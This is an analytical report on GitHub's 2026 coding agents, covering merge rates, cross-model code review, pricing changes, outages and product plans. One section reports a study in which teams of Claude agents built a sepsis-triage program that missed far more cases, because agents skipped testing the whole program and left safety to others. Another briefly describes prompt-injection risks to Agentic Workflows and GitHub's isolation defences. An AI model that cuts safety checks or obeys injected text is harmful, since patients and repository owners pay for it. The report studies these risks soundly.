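Codex leads clearly in the raw figures, but Claude Code leads after the adjustment. Claude Code's lead over Codex is not statistically significant and rests on only 219 pull requests from Claude Code, against 6,057 from Codex. Its lead over Copilot is significant.

Part of the gap in the raw rates comes from the agents doing different tasks. Bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's pull requests in the smaller AIDev set but only 20% of Codex's, and developers accepted Copilot's fixes less often than its documentation changes. The mix of tasks can't explain the whole gap, because Codex also had a higher acceptance rate than Copilot within every type of task. But tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. In one repository that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe, the developers merged a small Codex change to the test setup within about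 a day. A later, larger Codex change stayed open for about five weeks before a developer closed it as incomplete.

How people start an agent may matter even more. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign issues to Copilot, which opens the pull request itself, whereas developers start Codex and Claude Code directly. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that people initiated at least 95.6% of the pull requests from Codex and Claude Code, while agents initiated at least 96% of Copilot's.

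This could inflate Codex's merge rate, because its users can review a result before opening a pull request. Suppose Codex and Copilot each complete six tasks out of ten. The Codex user discards three of the four failures and opens seven pull requests, of which the team merges six, for a merge rate of 86%. Copilot opens a draft pull request for every task, so its rate is 60%. On Agent HQ, all three agents normally open a draft for each assigned issue, which removes much of this difference.

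Review habits also differ greatly between repositories. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open, even after controlling for the agent, the size of the change and the repository's popularity. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents' work than for people's. An agent used mostly in permissive repositories will therefore have a high merge rate whatever the quality of its code.

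A merge may not even mean that anyone reviewed the code. More than half of the merged agent pull requests in Russo's data were merged within six minutes of being opened. In repositories where both agents and people contributed, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. According to Rahman and colleagues, 98.2% of Codex's pull requests drew no review comments. Some developers probably checked Codex's work before opening the pull request, but others may have trusted it without checking.

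These differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether maintainers accept agents' pull requests more or less often than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes this disagreement. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, and found that the agents' were no more likely to introduce bugs.

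Giving every agent the same issue in the same repository would allow a fairer comparison. A team could record which agent's fix it merged each time, but it would need many tasks before drawing conclusions. If Claude and Codex were equally good, Claude would still win at least 12 issues out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Giving one task to three agents triples the number of pull requests, and people already leave few reviews on pull requests written by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of the agent-written pull requests in the smaller AIDev set had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Maintainers may have read some of the code without commenting, so the share that no person checked is probably lower.

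When people do review AI-generated code, it takes them slightly more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion than with code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) puts that study's sample at 278,790 review conversations and notes that people often steer the agent during a review instead of judging the code independently. A team that can't properly review one agent's fix won't gain much from assigning the same task to three agents.

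### When one agent reviews another

One way to save time is to let agents review each other's code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 through the command-line versions of Claude Code and Codex. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem, and a reviewer, which could not run the code, returned either the same program or a corrected one. The table shows how many of the 116 medium and hard problems each combination solved.

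| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviewed it | Codex reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's programs, it fixed 26 that had failed and broke 5 that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13. In one case Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, so the results may mean only that a better model should check a weaker one. Even the best pairing solved slightly fewer problems than Claude alone and cost nearly twice as much.

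The experiment probably made the harm worse by requiring each reviewer to return a complete program, which made it easy to rewrite code that already worked. On GitHub, a reviewing agent can leave a comment instead, and the team can run tests before accepting a change.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers that only reported problems. They reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The two models found partly different errors. Of the errors that either one found, both found 41.2%.

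This supports using reviewers from two companies, but less strongly than it first appears. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Some of Song's records for the Claude reviews also lack the models' original output, which makes them harder to check. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

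GitHub has built this kind of review into Copilot CLI. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic that can use a different model to examine Copilot's plans, code and tests. Originally, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work when the customer had chosen a Claude model. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for sessions with a GPT model.

GitHub tested the critic on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review*, adding the critic to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the more powerful Claude Opus. A GPT model's advice helped a Claude model in this test, although Codex's reviews had made Claude's programs worse in the test by Xiang and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the critic only lists its most important concerns and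 leaves the changes to the main agent. Sonnet also had more room to improve than Opus.

People may still ignore an agent's advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also asked for explanations and shared knowledge about the project.

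### Why a team of agents can be less careful than one

Agents can also check less when they work as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager split a programming task into eight parts, and the coders worked on them in a shared folder.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.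 The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for much less of the gap in another task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points.

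The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped the more capable models somewhat in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

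Unlike these teams, Claude, Codex and Copilot each have the whole bug to fix when they are assigned to the same GitHub issue. They work on separate branches and don't need each other's work to finish. None of them has been told that a teammate is handling the rest, so the study gives no reason to expect them to be less careful than an agent working alone.

The findings are more relevant to GitHub's suggestion of separate review roles. If one agent checks the architecture and another the edge cases, neither is assigned to check that the user can now enter a birthday on 29 February. The calendar team could ask one agent to test the finished app end to end, or give that job to a named colleague.

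### A judge for competing results

At its Universe conference in October 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a preview of an easier way to compare attempts in VS Code. Developers can run several models and harnesses on the same task and see the results side by side. They can also ask a "Judge model" to recommend one, or choose "Synthesize" to combine ideas from different attempts. The feature is part of the Agents window, a view for giving tasks to agents instead of editing code directly, which GitHub (2026) had brought to the regular edition of VS Code as a preview in May.

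The calendar developer could run Claude in Anthropic's harness and a GPT model in Copilot's, then compare the two fixes without opening a pull request for each. If the judge recommended Claude's smaller change, the developer could use Synthesize to keep that change and add a test from the other attempt. Colleagues might then review only one pull request, which would largely solve the problem of reviewing three.

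The judge is meant to help with the hardest part of parallel work, choosing the right result, but GitHub didn't report in its announcement how often the judge picks a working solution. The judge may also be biased, since earlier research cited by Song found that models prefer their own output. A developer comparing Claude with Codex could reduce this risk by using a judge from a third company.

Combining attempts is also risky, because the result is a new program that none of the agents tested. Claude's rule and Codex's date library could each work alone but conflict when combined. The harmful rewrites in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues show how easily a model can break working code while trying to improve it. The developer should run all the tests again on the combined version.

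### The missing test

As of December 2026, neither GitHub nor outside researchers appear to have published a controlled test of giving one task to several agents in Agent HQ. GitHub's closest comparison tested Copilot CLI against Claude Code and against Codex CLI, with both harnesses in each pair running the same model. Copilot CLI completed about as many tasks as the others and used fewer tokens in most cases. The comparison did not test whether a team gets better code by running several agents and choosing among their results.

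A useful test would give the same issues to one agent once, to one agent three times, and to three different agents. Reviewers would choose what to merge without knowing which agent wrote it, and the researchers would then run hidden tests on the merged code and measure review time. A second or third attempt by the same model can succeed where the first failed, so the repeated runs are needed to tell whether a gain came from using different agents or just from trying more than once.

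## How growing agent use changed prices and strained GitHub in 2026

In February 2026 a Pro subscriber could assign one bug to Copilot, Claude and Codex for three premium requests, or about ten cents' worth of the subscription. GitHub stopped accepting new individual subscribers in April and switched to charging by tokens in June, so that price lasted less than four months. Agents of all kinds were also sending GitHub far more code than before, and in August a surge in traffic disrupted much of the site for nearly eight hours.

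### Why one price per session failed

At launch, each session cost one premium request, as IT Brief New Zealand reported in February. The price did not depend on how much text the model processed. Longer sessions used more Actions minutes, but those minutes covered only the temporary machine.

Suppose nine sessions in ten use 10 cents' worth of tokens, and the tenth, a long rewrite, uses $5 worth. The average is 59 cents. If GitHub charged that for every session, customers with small bugs would pay almost six times what their sessions cost, while customers with long tasks would pay far less than theirs cost and have an incentive to run more. In practice, a Pro subscriber who spent the whole allowance on agents paid 3.3 cents a session, less than the cost of even the short sessions in this example.

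Willison (2026) pointed out in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that longer requests cut into GitHub's margins under per-request pricing. GitHub made the same point when it announced the new billing, saying that a quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same. Claude and Codex sessions on github.com must finish within 59 minutes, so the longest sessions probably ran in an editor or a terminal. But customers could start many cloud sessions at once, and each could use far more tokens than a chat question.

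### GitHub pauses sign-ups in April

On 20 April GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to Pro, Pro+ and its student plan to serve existing customers more reliably. GitHub said, as quoted by Willison, that "long-running, parallelized sessions" used far more resources than it had designed the plans for. It had encouraged some of this itself in its February launch post, which suggested giving the same task to three agents.

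GitHub tightened usage limits for existing subscribers, with Pro+ allowing more than five times as much use as Pro. It also removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro and kept only the newest, Opus 4.7, on Pro+. GitHub had begun letting customers choose a model for the Claude agent six days earlier. If the removal covered that agent as well as Copilot's own menu, Pro subscribers had Opus there for less than a week.

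GitHub (2026) let subscribers who disliked the changes cancel without paying for April if they contacted support by 20 May. GitHub also stopped selling Copilot Business through its website that week, though companies that already had it could continue.

### AI credits replace premium requests

GitHub announced the larger change on 27 April. From 1 June, customers would pay for the tokens a model processed, at that model's list price. According to Foley's *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (2026), GitHub measures this use in AI credits worth one cent each.

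The bill is based on the tokens a model reads and writes, and on cached tokens, which are repeated text that the supplier recently processed and usually charges less for. GitHub's *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing* lists third-party coding agents among the features that use credits, so the change covered Claude and Codex as well as Copilot. Code completion in the editor remained unlimited on paid plans.

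| Plan | Monthly price | Included credits per month | Temporary allowance, June to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,000 | None |
| Pro+ | $39 | 3,900 | None |
| Max | Not given at launch | More than Pro+, amount not given at launch | None |
| Business | $19 per user | 1,900 per user | 3,000 per user |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 per user | 7,000 per user |

In May, subscribers could download a record of their past use with an estimate of what it would have cost in credits. The estimate was useful because GitHub was about to stop letting customers who ran out of premium requests continue with a cheaper model. From June, customers who ran out had to wait for the next month, upgrade, or set a budget for extra credits. GitHub also reserved the right to limit how many extra credits an individual could buy, based on their past use and billing history.

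Annual subscribers to Pro and Pro+ kept premium requests until their plans expired, so someone who bought a plan just before the April pause could still be using them in early 2027. GitHub had long counted one request to an expensive model as several, and it raised these multipliers for annual subscribers on 1 June. Even before then, each request to Opus 4.7 counted as 15 once an introductory offer ended on 30 April, which cut a Pro+ allowance of 1,500 to 100 such requests. When an annual plan ends, the customer moves to Copilot Free unless they choose a monthly plan. They can also switch early and receive credit for the remaining months.

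GitHub launched Copilot Max on 1 June for individuals who needed more than Pro+, but at first sold it only as an upgrade for existing subscribers. On 17 June, eight weeks into the pause on new sign-ups, GitHub announced in *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) that Student, Pro, Pro+ and Max would open to new customers gradually over the next couple of weeks.

In October GitHub went further and let Enterprise customers use every Copilot feature without a subscription, paying only for the credits they used. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* that customers had to arrange this through GitHub's sales team at first. A company whose developers use Claude only occasionally no longer has to buy each of them a monthly plan.

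### How companies can limit their bills

A company's credits go into a shared pool. If the calendar team has ten developers on the Business plan, it gets 19,000 credits a month, and one developer can use 6,000 while colleagues use less. Under premium requests, each person had a separate allowance, and any unused part went to waste.

Sharing also means that one developer running several long sessions could use up everyone's credits. Administrators can therefore set budgets for the whole enterprise, a cost centre (a group of users whose spending a company tracks together), or a single user. A user's budget limits all the credits they use, including those from the shared pool. GitHub emails administrators when someone approaches the limit. Once the pool runs out, the company can pay for more at list prices or stop further use.

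The temporary allowance made the first bills a poor guide to later ones. In September, the calendar team's pool fell from 30,000 credits to 19,000. If its developers had grown used to running several agents over the summer, they would have had to cut back by more than a third or pay extra.

### The cost of giving one bug to three agents

In February 2026, assigning the 29 February issue to Copilot, Claude and Codex used three of a Pro subscriber's 300 monthly premium requests, which were enough to assign 100 issues to all three agents.

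After June, the cost depends on how many tokens each agent uses. Suppose each agent calls its model 20 times and sends an average of 40,000 tokens per call, because the harness resends the earlier conversation each time. That makes 800,000 input tokens per agent, most of them cached. The prices below are assumptions, and actual prices vary by model.

| Tokens in one session | Number | Assumed price per million | Cost |
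|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Cached input | 700,000 | $0.30 | $0.21 |
| Output | 10,000 | $15.00 | $0.15 |
| Total | 810,000 | | $0.66 |

One session therefore uses 66 credits, and three use 198, about a fifth of a Pro subscriber's monthly credits. The subscriber can now assign five such issues a month to all three agents, down from 100 in February. With one agent per issue, the monthly allowance covers 15 issues, down from 300. Actions minutes are counted separately under both systems.

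If the task were a long rewrite that used ten times as many tokens, three attempts would cost 1,980 credits, nearly two months of a Pro allowance. In February, the same attempts would still have cost three premium requests. A model at twice the assumed prices would double every figure.

The new billing also gives developers more reason to start agents one at a time. If each of three agents has an independent 60% chance of fixing the bug, a developer who stops at the first success needs 1.56 sessions on average, or about 103 credits, roughly half the cost of starting all three together.

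### What users objected to

Much of the anger in April was about how GitHub handled the changes. *GitHub Copilot May 2026 Changes* criticized GitHub for pausing sign-ups "quietly", with no end date or alternative for people who wanted to join. Willison found the notice unclear. GitHub acknowledged users' frustration and admitted it needed to explain its limits better.

The objection to AI credits themselves was that customers can't easily predict their bills. Sanfilippo, whom Foley quotes, warned that token use is hard to forecast and control, and advised customers to watch their costs closely. A developer who assigns an issue doesn't know whether the agent will find the faulty rule at once or spend half an hour reading unrelated files. AI credits moved that risk to the customer from GitHub, which had carried it under the February terms.

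GitHub replied that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost", meaning the cost of running the models, and couldn't keep doing so. It published no figures, but the claim is believable. A Pro subscriber who used 300 premium requests on sessions like the one above would have consumed $198 worth of tokens for $10. GitHub may pay less than list price for some models, but it would need a discount of about 95% to break even on that customer.

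GitHub also emphasised that plan prices weren't changing. Subscription fees did stay the same, but heavy users of agents got much less for them. People who mainly asked short questions stood to lose less, since a quick question to a small model can use a fraction of a credit.

### How fast activity on GitHub grew

Agents add to GitHub's work even when another company runs and bills them, because most of their code still needs a host such as GitHub. In a post from early April that eddyg quoted on a programmers' forum, Kyle Daigle wrote that customers had already used 2.1 billion Actions minutes that week. The weekly figure was 1 billion in 2025 and 500 million in 2023. At Microsoft's developer conference in June, GitHub (2026) reported more than 1.4 billion commits a month and over 2 billion Actions minutes a week.

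GitHub published the largest figures in October, in its annual Octoverse report. Developers and agents made 17.9 billion pushes in the year to 30 September, more than in the previous two years combined. Each push sends one or more commits to GitHub. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that agents had written the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March.

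| Period | Activity on GitHub |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 billion Actions minutes a week |
| April 2026 | 2.1 billion Actions minutes in part of one week |
| June 2026 | More than 1.4 billion commits a month |
| August 2026 | 2.9 billion commits a month |
| September 2026 | 7.38 billion commits, and about 110 million pull requests started by agents |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 34.3 billion commits, sent in 17.9 billion pushes, and 1.3 billion pull requests merged |

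The commit figures are inconsistent. Even if every month up to April had matched April's 1.4 billion, and every month from May to August had matched August's 2.9 billion, the year's total would be about 29 billion instead of 34.3 billion. GitHub probably counted commits differently in different reports, so the jump from August to September may be smaller than it looks.

GitHub counted about six times as many agent-started pull requests in September as in March, which puts March's number at around 18 million. Combined with the percentages, this implies that all pull requests rose from roughly 108 million to as many as 275 million. Pull requests that agents didn't start also grew, from about 90 million to 165 million. Agents therefore account for a little over half of the increase, although people may also have used AI to write some of the rest.

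None of this measures the quality of the code. Jay Parikh made a similar point at Universe when he said that completed work matters, "not more code".

### How much of the load came from Claude and Codex

GitHub doesn't appear to have published the number of Claude and Codex sessions in Agent HQ, or their share of commits, pull requests or Actions minutes. The 40% figure covers agents in general, so it can't be used to estimate these numbers. For example, someone who runs Claude Code on a laptop and pushes the result to GitHub adds to the site's traffic without using Agent HQ.

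The timing suggests that Agent HQ wasn't the main cause of the growth. Weekly Actions minutes had doubled between 2023 and 2025, before Claude or Codex was available on GitHub. The sharpest growth came around June, and GitHub linked it to better models, better agent tools and more work in the cloud, but didn't say how much each contributed.

Agent activity kept rising after GitHub switched to AI credits. If most of those agents had been running on Copilot subscriptions, the higher cost should have slowed that growth. Many were probably running on plans bought directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor, though some Copilot customers may have paid more.

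### The outage of 17 August

The growth led to an outage at GitHub on 17 August. It lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and disrupted the website, sign-ins, Actions, issues, pull requests and Copilot, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) by Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer. GitHub's later monthly report gives the duration as 7 hours and 35 minutes.

It began when traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States. One service there relied on a sidecar, a helper program that handles its network traffic. The sidecar reached its limit, and GitHub's system didn't add capacity. Requests piled up until several load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, couldn't accept more connections. Requests to check users' identities also passed through these machines, so the problem spread to every service that depended on those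 checks.

Recovery was slow partly because a bug made Copilot's software retry repeatedly when it failed to sign in, which added traffic while engineers were trying to reduce it. The engineers moved some traffic to another data centre, shut down the overloaded load balancers and blocked the repeated requests. Then they let traffic return gradually.

Fedorov blamed the outage on a lack of capacity and wrote that no change to code or configuration had caused it, which is accurate but incomplete. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes GitHub's first technical account, in which the company attributed the missing capacity to a "misconfigured policy" that monitored the service but not its sidecar. The error wasn't new, but extra machines alone wouldn't have fixed it.

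Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who had written about handling overload at Google, also disagreed with GitHub's emphasis. In a comment quoted in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026), he argued that some part of any large system will eventually run out of capacity. He said a well-designed system rejects the least important requests and keeps the rest working, but GitHub's collapsed instead. GitHub's plans partly support his argument. After the outage, it limited how often its services could retry failed requests and began separating critical systems so that one failure was less likely to bring down others.

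The outage also showed a disadvantage of doing everything in one place. On 17 August, a calendar team that relied on Agent HQ could have lost access to the issue, the agent, the tests and the review at once, while a developer running Claude Code locally could have kept fixing the bug and pushed the result later.

### Other failures in August

GitHub (2026) reported four other incidents that month. On 6 August, a routine update briefly reduced the capacity of Actions, which was already close to its limit. A large share of jobs failed to start or finish, and the incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. Claude and Codex run on Actions when they work in the cloud, so their sessions were probably affected, although GitHub didn't mention them. Actions failed again on 26 August, when a burst of activity overloaded a database.

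The other two incidents began with outside suppliers. On 20 August, a database outage delayed status updates from Copilot's cloud agent for at least 54 organisations, but the agent still finished its tasks. A week later, many requests to the Kimi K3 model failed because of a problem at the company running it. Customers could continue by choosing another model, because the site offered models from several suppliers.

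GitHub reported nine incidents in May, six in June and eight in July. It had five in August. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted only two in September, but GitHub had eight again in October. These counts don't measure severity, since three of the August incidents lasted more than seven hours each.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asked why GitHub was struggling when its load had grown only about 3.5 times over two years. Fedorov explained that a single pull request can involve code storage, permissions, tests, search, notifications and several databases. If one of these slows down, requests queue up in the others. So when three agents each open a pull request for the same bug, they triple the work in many of these systems, not only in code storage.

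### More machines and a new way to store code

GitHub responded first by adding hardware. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reported in October that GitHub had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year. Its existing data centres had no electrical power left for more machines, so it also sped up its move to Azure. Azure handled 12% of GitHub's load in May and about 58% by the time of Fedorov's post. *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) reported in October that GitHub had copied all but about one in ten million of its repositories to Azure.

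GitHub is also redesigning the system that stores repositories. The new architecture separates the computers that process requests from the storage that holds the code, and GitHub expects it to increase total throughput 35-fold, according to Hüber in *GitHub*. Raman and Celenza (2026) explain in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* that the goal is to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. This matters most for companies that keep nearly all their code in one enormous repository, and the calendar team, with three agents on a small project, doesn't need it.

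GitHub plans to offer the new architecture in 2027, the Japanese news site クラウド Watch reported in *「GitHub Universe 2026」開幕* (2026). Until then, GitHub has to handle the growth by adding machines and repairing its current system.

### Cursor plans a rival to GitHub

Cursor saw an opportunity in GitHub's troubles. Before the August outage, The Information reported that Cursor was developing a product, code-named Origin, to replace some of GitHub's core functions and planned to announce it that summer. Engineers from Graphite, a code-review company Cursor had bought in 2025, were leading the work.

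Origin was a more direct threat to GitHub than Cursor's code editor, because developers who used the editor could still keep their repositories on GitHub. Origin was supposed to host repositories itself and provide security reviews, scheduled tests and connections to other software. A team that moved to it might no longer need GitHub, and Microsoft would then lose the place where it sells access to Claude and Codex.

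GitHub's record activity gives no sign that customers were leaving in large numbers. Moving a repository is fairly easy, but a company also has to move its issues, tests and access rules, and few would do that because of a single outage. Repeated outages would give them a stronger reason, especially if Cursor could show that its service stayed up under the same load.

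## Which promised agents arrived, and GitHub's move to automatic model choice

In October 2025, GitHub promised coding agents from five companies. By December 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had agents working on GitHub. Google and xAI supplied models to Copilot instead, and Cognition's agent apparently never arrived. Meanwhile, GitHub built Copilot Fusion, which picks the models for each task so that customers don't have to compare suppliers.

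### The promises, thirteen months later

In late June 2026, GitHub's documentation listed models for only two third-party agents, Claude and Codex. GitHub doesn't appear to have announced Google's Jules, Cognition's Devin or an agent from xAI since then. It had promised them for the coming months without naming a date, so it hasn't missed a deadline, but few customers would have expected to wait more than a year.

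Copilot did get models from two of the companies whose agents haven't arrived. GitHub added xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash during 2026. In November it added Gemini 4 Carbon for every paid plan except Pro (GitHub, 2026). The calendar team can therefore have a Google model correct the 29 February rule, but the model will work with Copilot's prompt and tools, whereas Jules would have brought Google's own harness. GitHub doesn't seem to have explained why the other agents haven't arrived. The partners may be as responsible as GitHub, since they can also sell their agents directly.

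Support for Copilot CLI is also missing. Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* reported in February that GitHub expected to let customers start Claude and Codex from Copilot CLI soon. GitHub's June list of places to start the agents included the Agents tab, issues, pull requests, the phone app and VS Code, but not the command line. Customers can pick a Claude model in Copilot CLI, but that is not the same as using the promised Claude agent.

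| What GitHub promised | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude and Codex on GitHub | Available since February, apparently still in public preview |
| Agents from Google, Cognition and xAI | No apparent release; Google and xAI supply models |
| Claude and Codex in Copilot CLI | Missing in June, no apparent release since |
| One interface on the web, phones, the editor and the command line | Released in October for Copilot's cloud sessions |
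| Control plane for administrators | Generally available since February |

The February launch was a public preview. GitHub still used that label in June and has apparently not declared either agent finished since. This matters most to companies with strict purchasing rules, because GitHub's promise to process data within one region covers only finished features. GitHub has moved faster with its own products. Copilot Fusion, for example, went from a research preview to general release in less than two months.

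GitHub has also moved away from the name Agent HQ. It wrote about "third-party agents", "coding agents" and "partner agents" in its June guide, and used the name neither there nor in its October announcements of Copilot Fusion and new features in the Copilot app. Parikh (2026), in *GitHub Universe 2026*, instead described GitHub as the "most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". GitHub doesn't appear to have formally retired the name, and the tools it covered still exist. Administrators have the control plane, which GitHub declared finished on 26 February, and developers follow sessions in the Agents tab.

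### Agent apps

Since mid-2026, other companies have had a different way to offer an agent on GitHub, the agent app, which a GitHub partner builds around its own service. GitHub says such an app might, for example, analyse how people use a product, look for security flaws, or add feature flags to a pull request. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release.

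Suppose the calendar team wants to try its new leap-year rule on a tenth of its users first. A developer mentions the flag company's agent in a comment on the pull request. The agent wraps the new rule in a flag and creates the matching switch in the flag company's system. Copilot could write the same code, but without a connection to that system, someone would have to set up the switch by hand.

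The partner behind an agent app supplies a prompt, a choice of model, tools, and a connection to its service through the Model Context Protocol. Copilot's cloud agent runs the app. An agent app is therefore close to the custom agents that GitHub announced in 2025, with access to a partner's service and data added. Unlike Claude, which has its own harness, an agent app uses Copilot's.

When someone first uses an agent app, GitHub asks them to let the app act on their behalf. GitHub then sends the partner's server a signed token that identifies the customer's account, so nobody has to copy passwords or keys between GitHub and the partner. An organisation has to install the app and turn on its agent features. If the organisation belongs to an enterprise, an administrator must also allow agent apps in the enterprise. Agent app sessions use the same AI credits as Copilot's own sessions.

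Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy had wanted companies such as SAP and Salesforce to join Agent HQ. Agent apps make that more practical because a software company can take part without building a coding agent. But they are still in preview, and GitHub takes little risk with them because every agent app increases Copilot use.

### Agentic Workflows

Claude, Codex and agent apps need someone to assign them a task. Agentic Workflows, which GitHub released for general use on 28 October, starts agents on a schedule or when a maintainer triggers it. The maintainer describes the job in ordinary English in a text file, and the tool converts it into the format that GitHub Actions uses (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The calendar team could write, "Each morning, read the new bug reports, label those about dates and suggest which file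 is at fault."

The ordinary tests would run as before, giving the same answer each time. An agent has to use judgement to decide whether a complaint is about dates, and GitHub recommends the workflows for jobs that need it, such as sorting issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation.

In the February technical preview, maintainers could run the workflows with Copilot CLI, Claude Code or Codex, according to IT Brief UK. GitHub has probably kept all three, though accounts of the October release mention coding agents without naming them. Claude and Codex run in these workflows as command-line tools inside an Actions job, without the issue assignment and session pages of the February Agent HQ launch. The workflow tool is open source and works on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans, but model use still costs money.

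By default, a run stops after using 1,000 AI credits ($10), about 15 times the 66 credits that a modest bug fix costs at the prices assumed earlier. If the calendar team's morning job reached the cap every day, it would use 30,000 credits a month, more than the 19,000 that ten developers get on the Business plan. A lower limit would suit a job as simple as labelling.

An agent that runs unattended on text from strangers is an obvious target for prompt injection, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the repository by default. The agent works in an isolated container behind a firewall and proposes changes, a second job scans the proposals for threats, and a third applies them. A team can require a person's approval before that last step. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that these protections don't cover workflows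 whose authors give the agent direct permission to write, or jobs that the authors add themselves. GitHub had released no adoption figures by mid-November, so it isn't known how many teams use the tool.

### The Copilot app and sessions that follow the developer

For larger tasks, GitHub offers the Copilot app, a desktop program for directing agents. In October, GitHub (2026) added projects to the app as a public preview. In a project, a customer describes a goal, adds relevant repositories, designs or Slack conversations, and chooses models and tools. Copilot then runs as many agents as the goal requires and returns the results for review.

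This removes the cloud sessions' limit of one repository per task. If the calendar team keeps its phone app in a separate repository, one request could produce a pull request in each. The app can also operate other programs on a Mac or Windows computer by clicking and typing, but it asks the user first, and companies can turn this feature off.

GitHub also let developers switch devices during a cloud session. A developer can start a session on a phone, give it new instructions from VS Code and check it on the website, while the agent keeps running on GitHub's machines. Developers can also open the session in the Copilot app or Copilot CLI, even if they started it with a Slack or Microsoft Teams message. In 2025, GitHub had promised a single mission control for all these places, and this comes close to it for Copilot. In its announcement, GitHub doesn't extend the feature to Claude or Codex.

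A new component called the Agent Host keeps Copilot sessions running on the developer's own computer after the editor's window closes. The developer can direct them from a phone as long as the computer stays on.

On the same day, the Copilot harness became the default for new sessions in VS Code. Copilot CLI and the Copilot app also run on that harness, and GitHub said the change would make agents behave more consistently. Developers can still choose Claude or Codex from a menu. The new default probably took few users from either, because it mainly replaced Microsoft's own older Local harness. But most people never change a default, so they will now use the harness on which GitHub builds its newest features.

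### How HydraFusion and Copilot Fusion choose models

One of those features is automatic model choice. Copilot's Auto setting already picked one model for each request. In September 2026, GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* introduced a research preview that could use several models on a single request. The preview began in Copilot CLI, and GitHub (2026) extended it to VS Code and the Copilot app on 30 September.

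HydraFusion first estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs. It then chooses from three procedures, picking the simplest one it predicts will do the job well enough.

- **Single:** one model does the whole task.
- **Cascade:** a cheaper model makes the first attempt, and a quality check either accepts the result or passes the task to a stronger model.
- **Critique:** one model writes a draft, a model from another family criticises it, and the first model revises it once.

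For the 29 February bug, a cheap model might write a rule that accepts every fourth year. In a cascade, the quality check should detect that the rule wrongly accepts 1900 and pass the bug to a stronger model, which starts again. In a critique, a Claude model might point out the mistake to a GPT model, which corrects its own code. The critic can't edit the files, so it can't directly break working code the way the reviewers did in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues.

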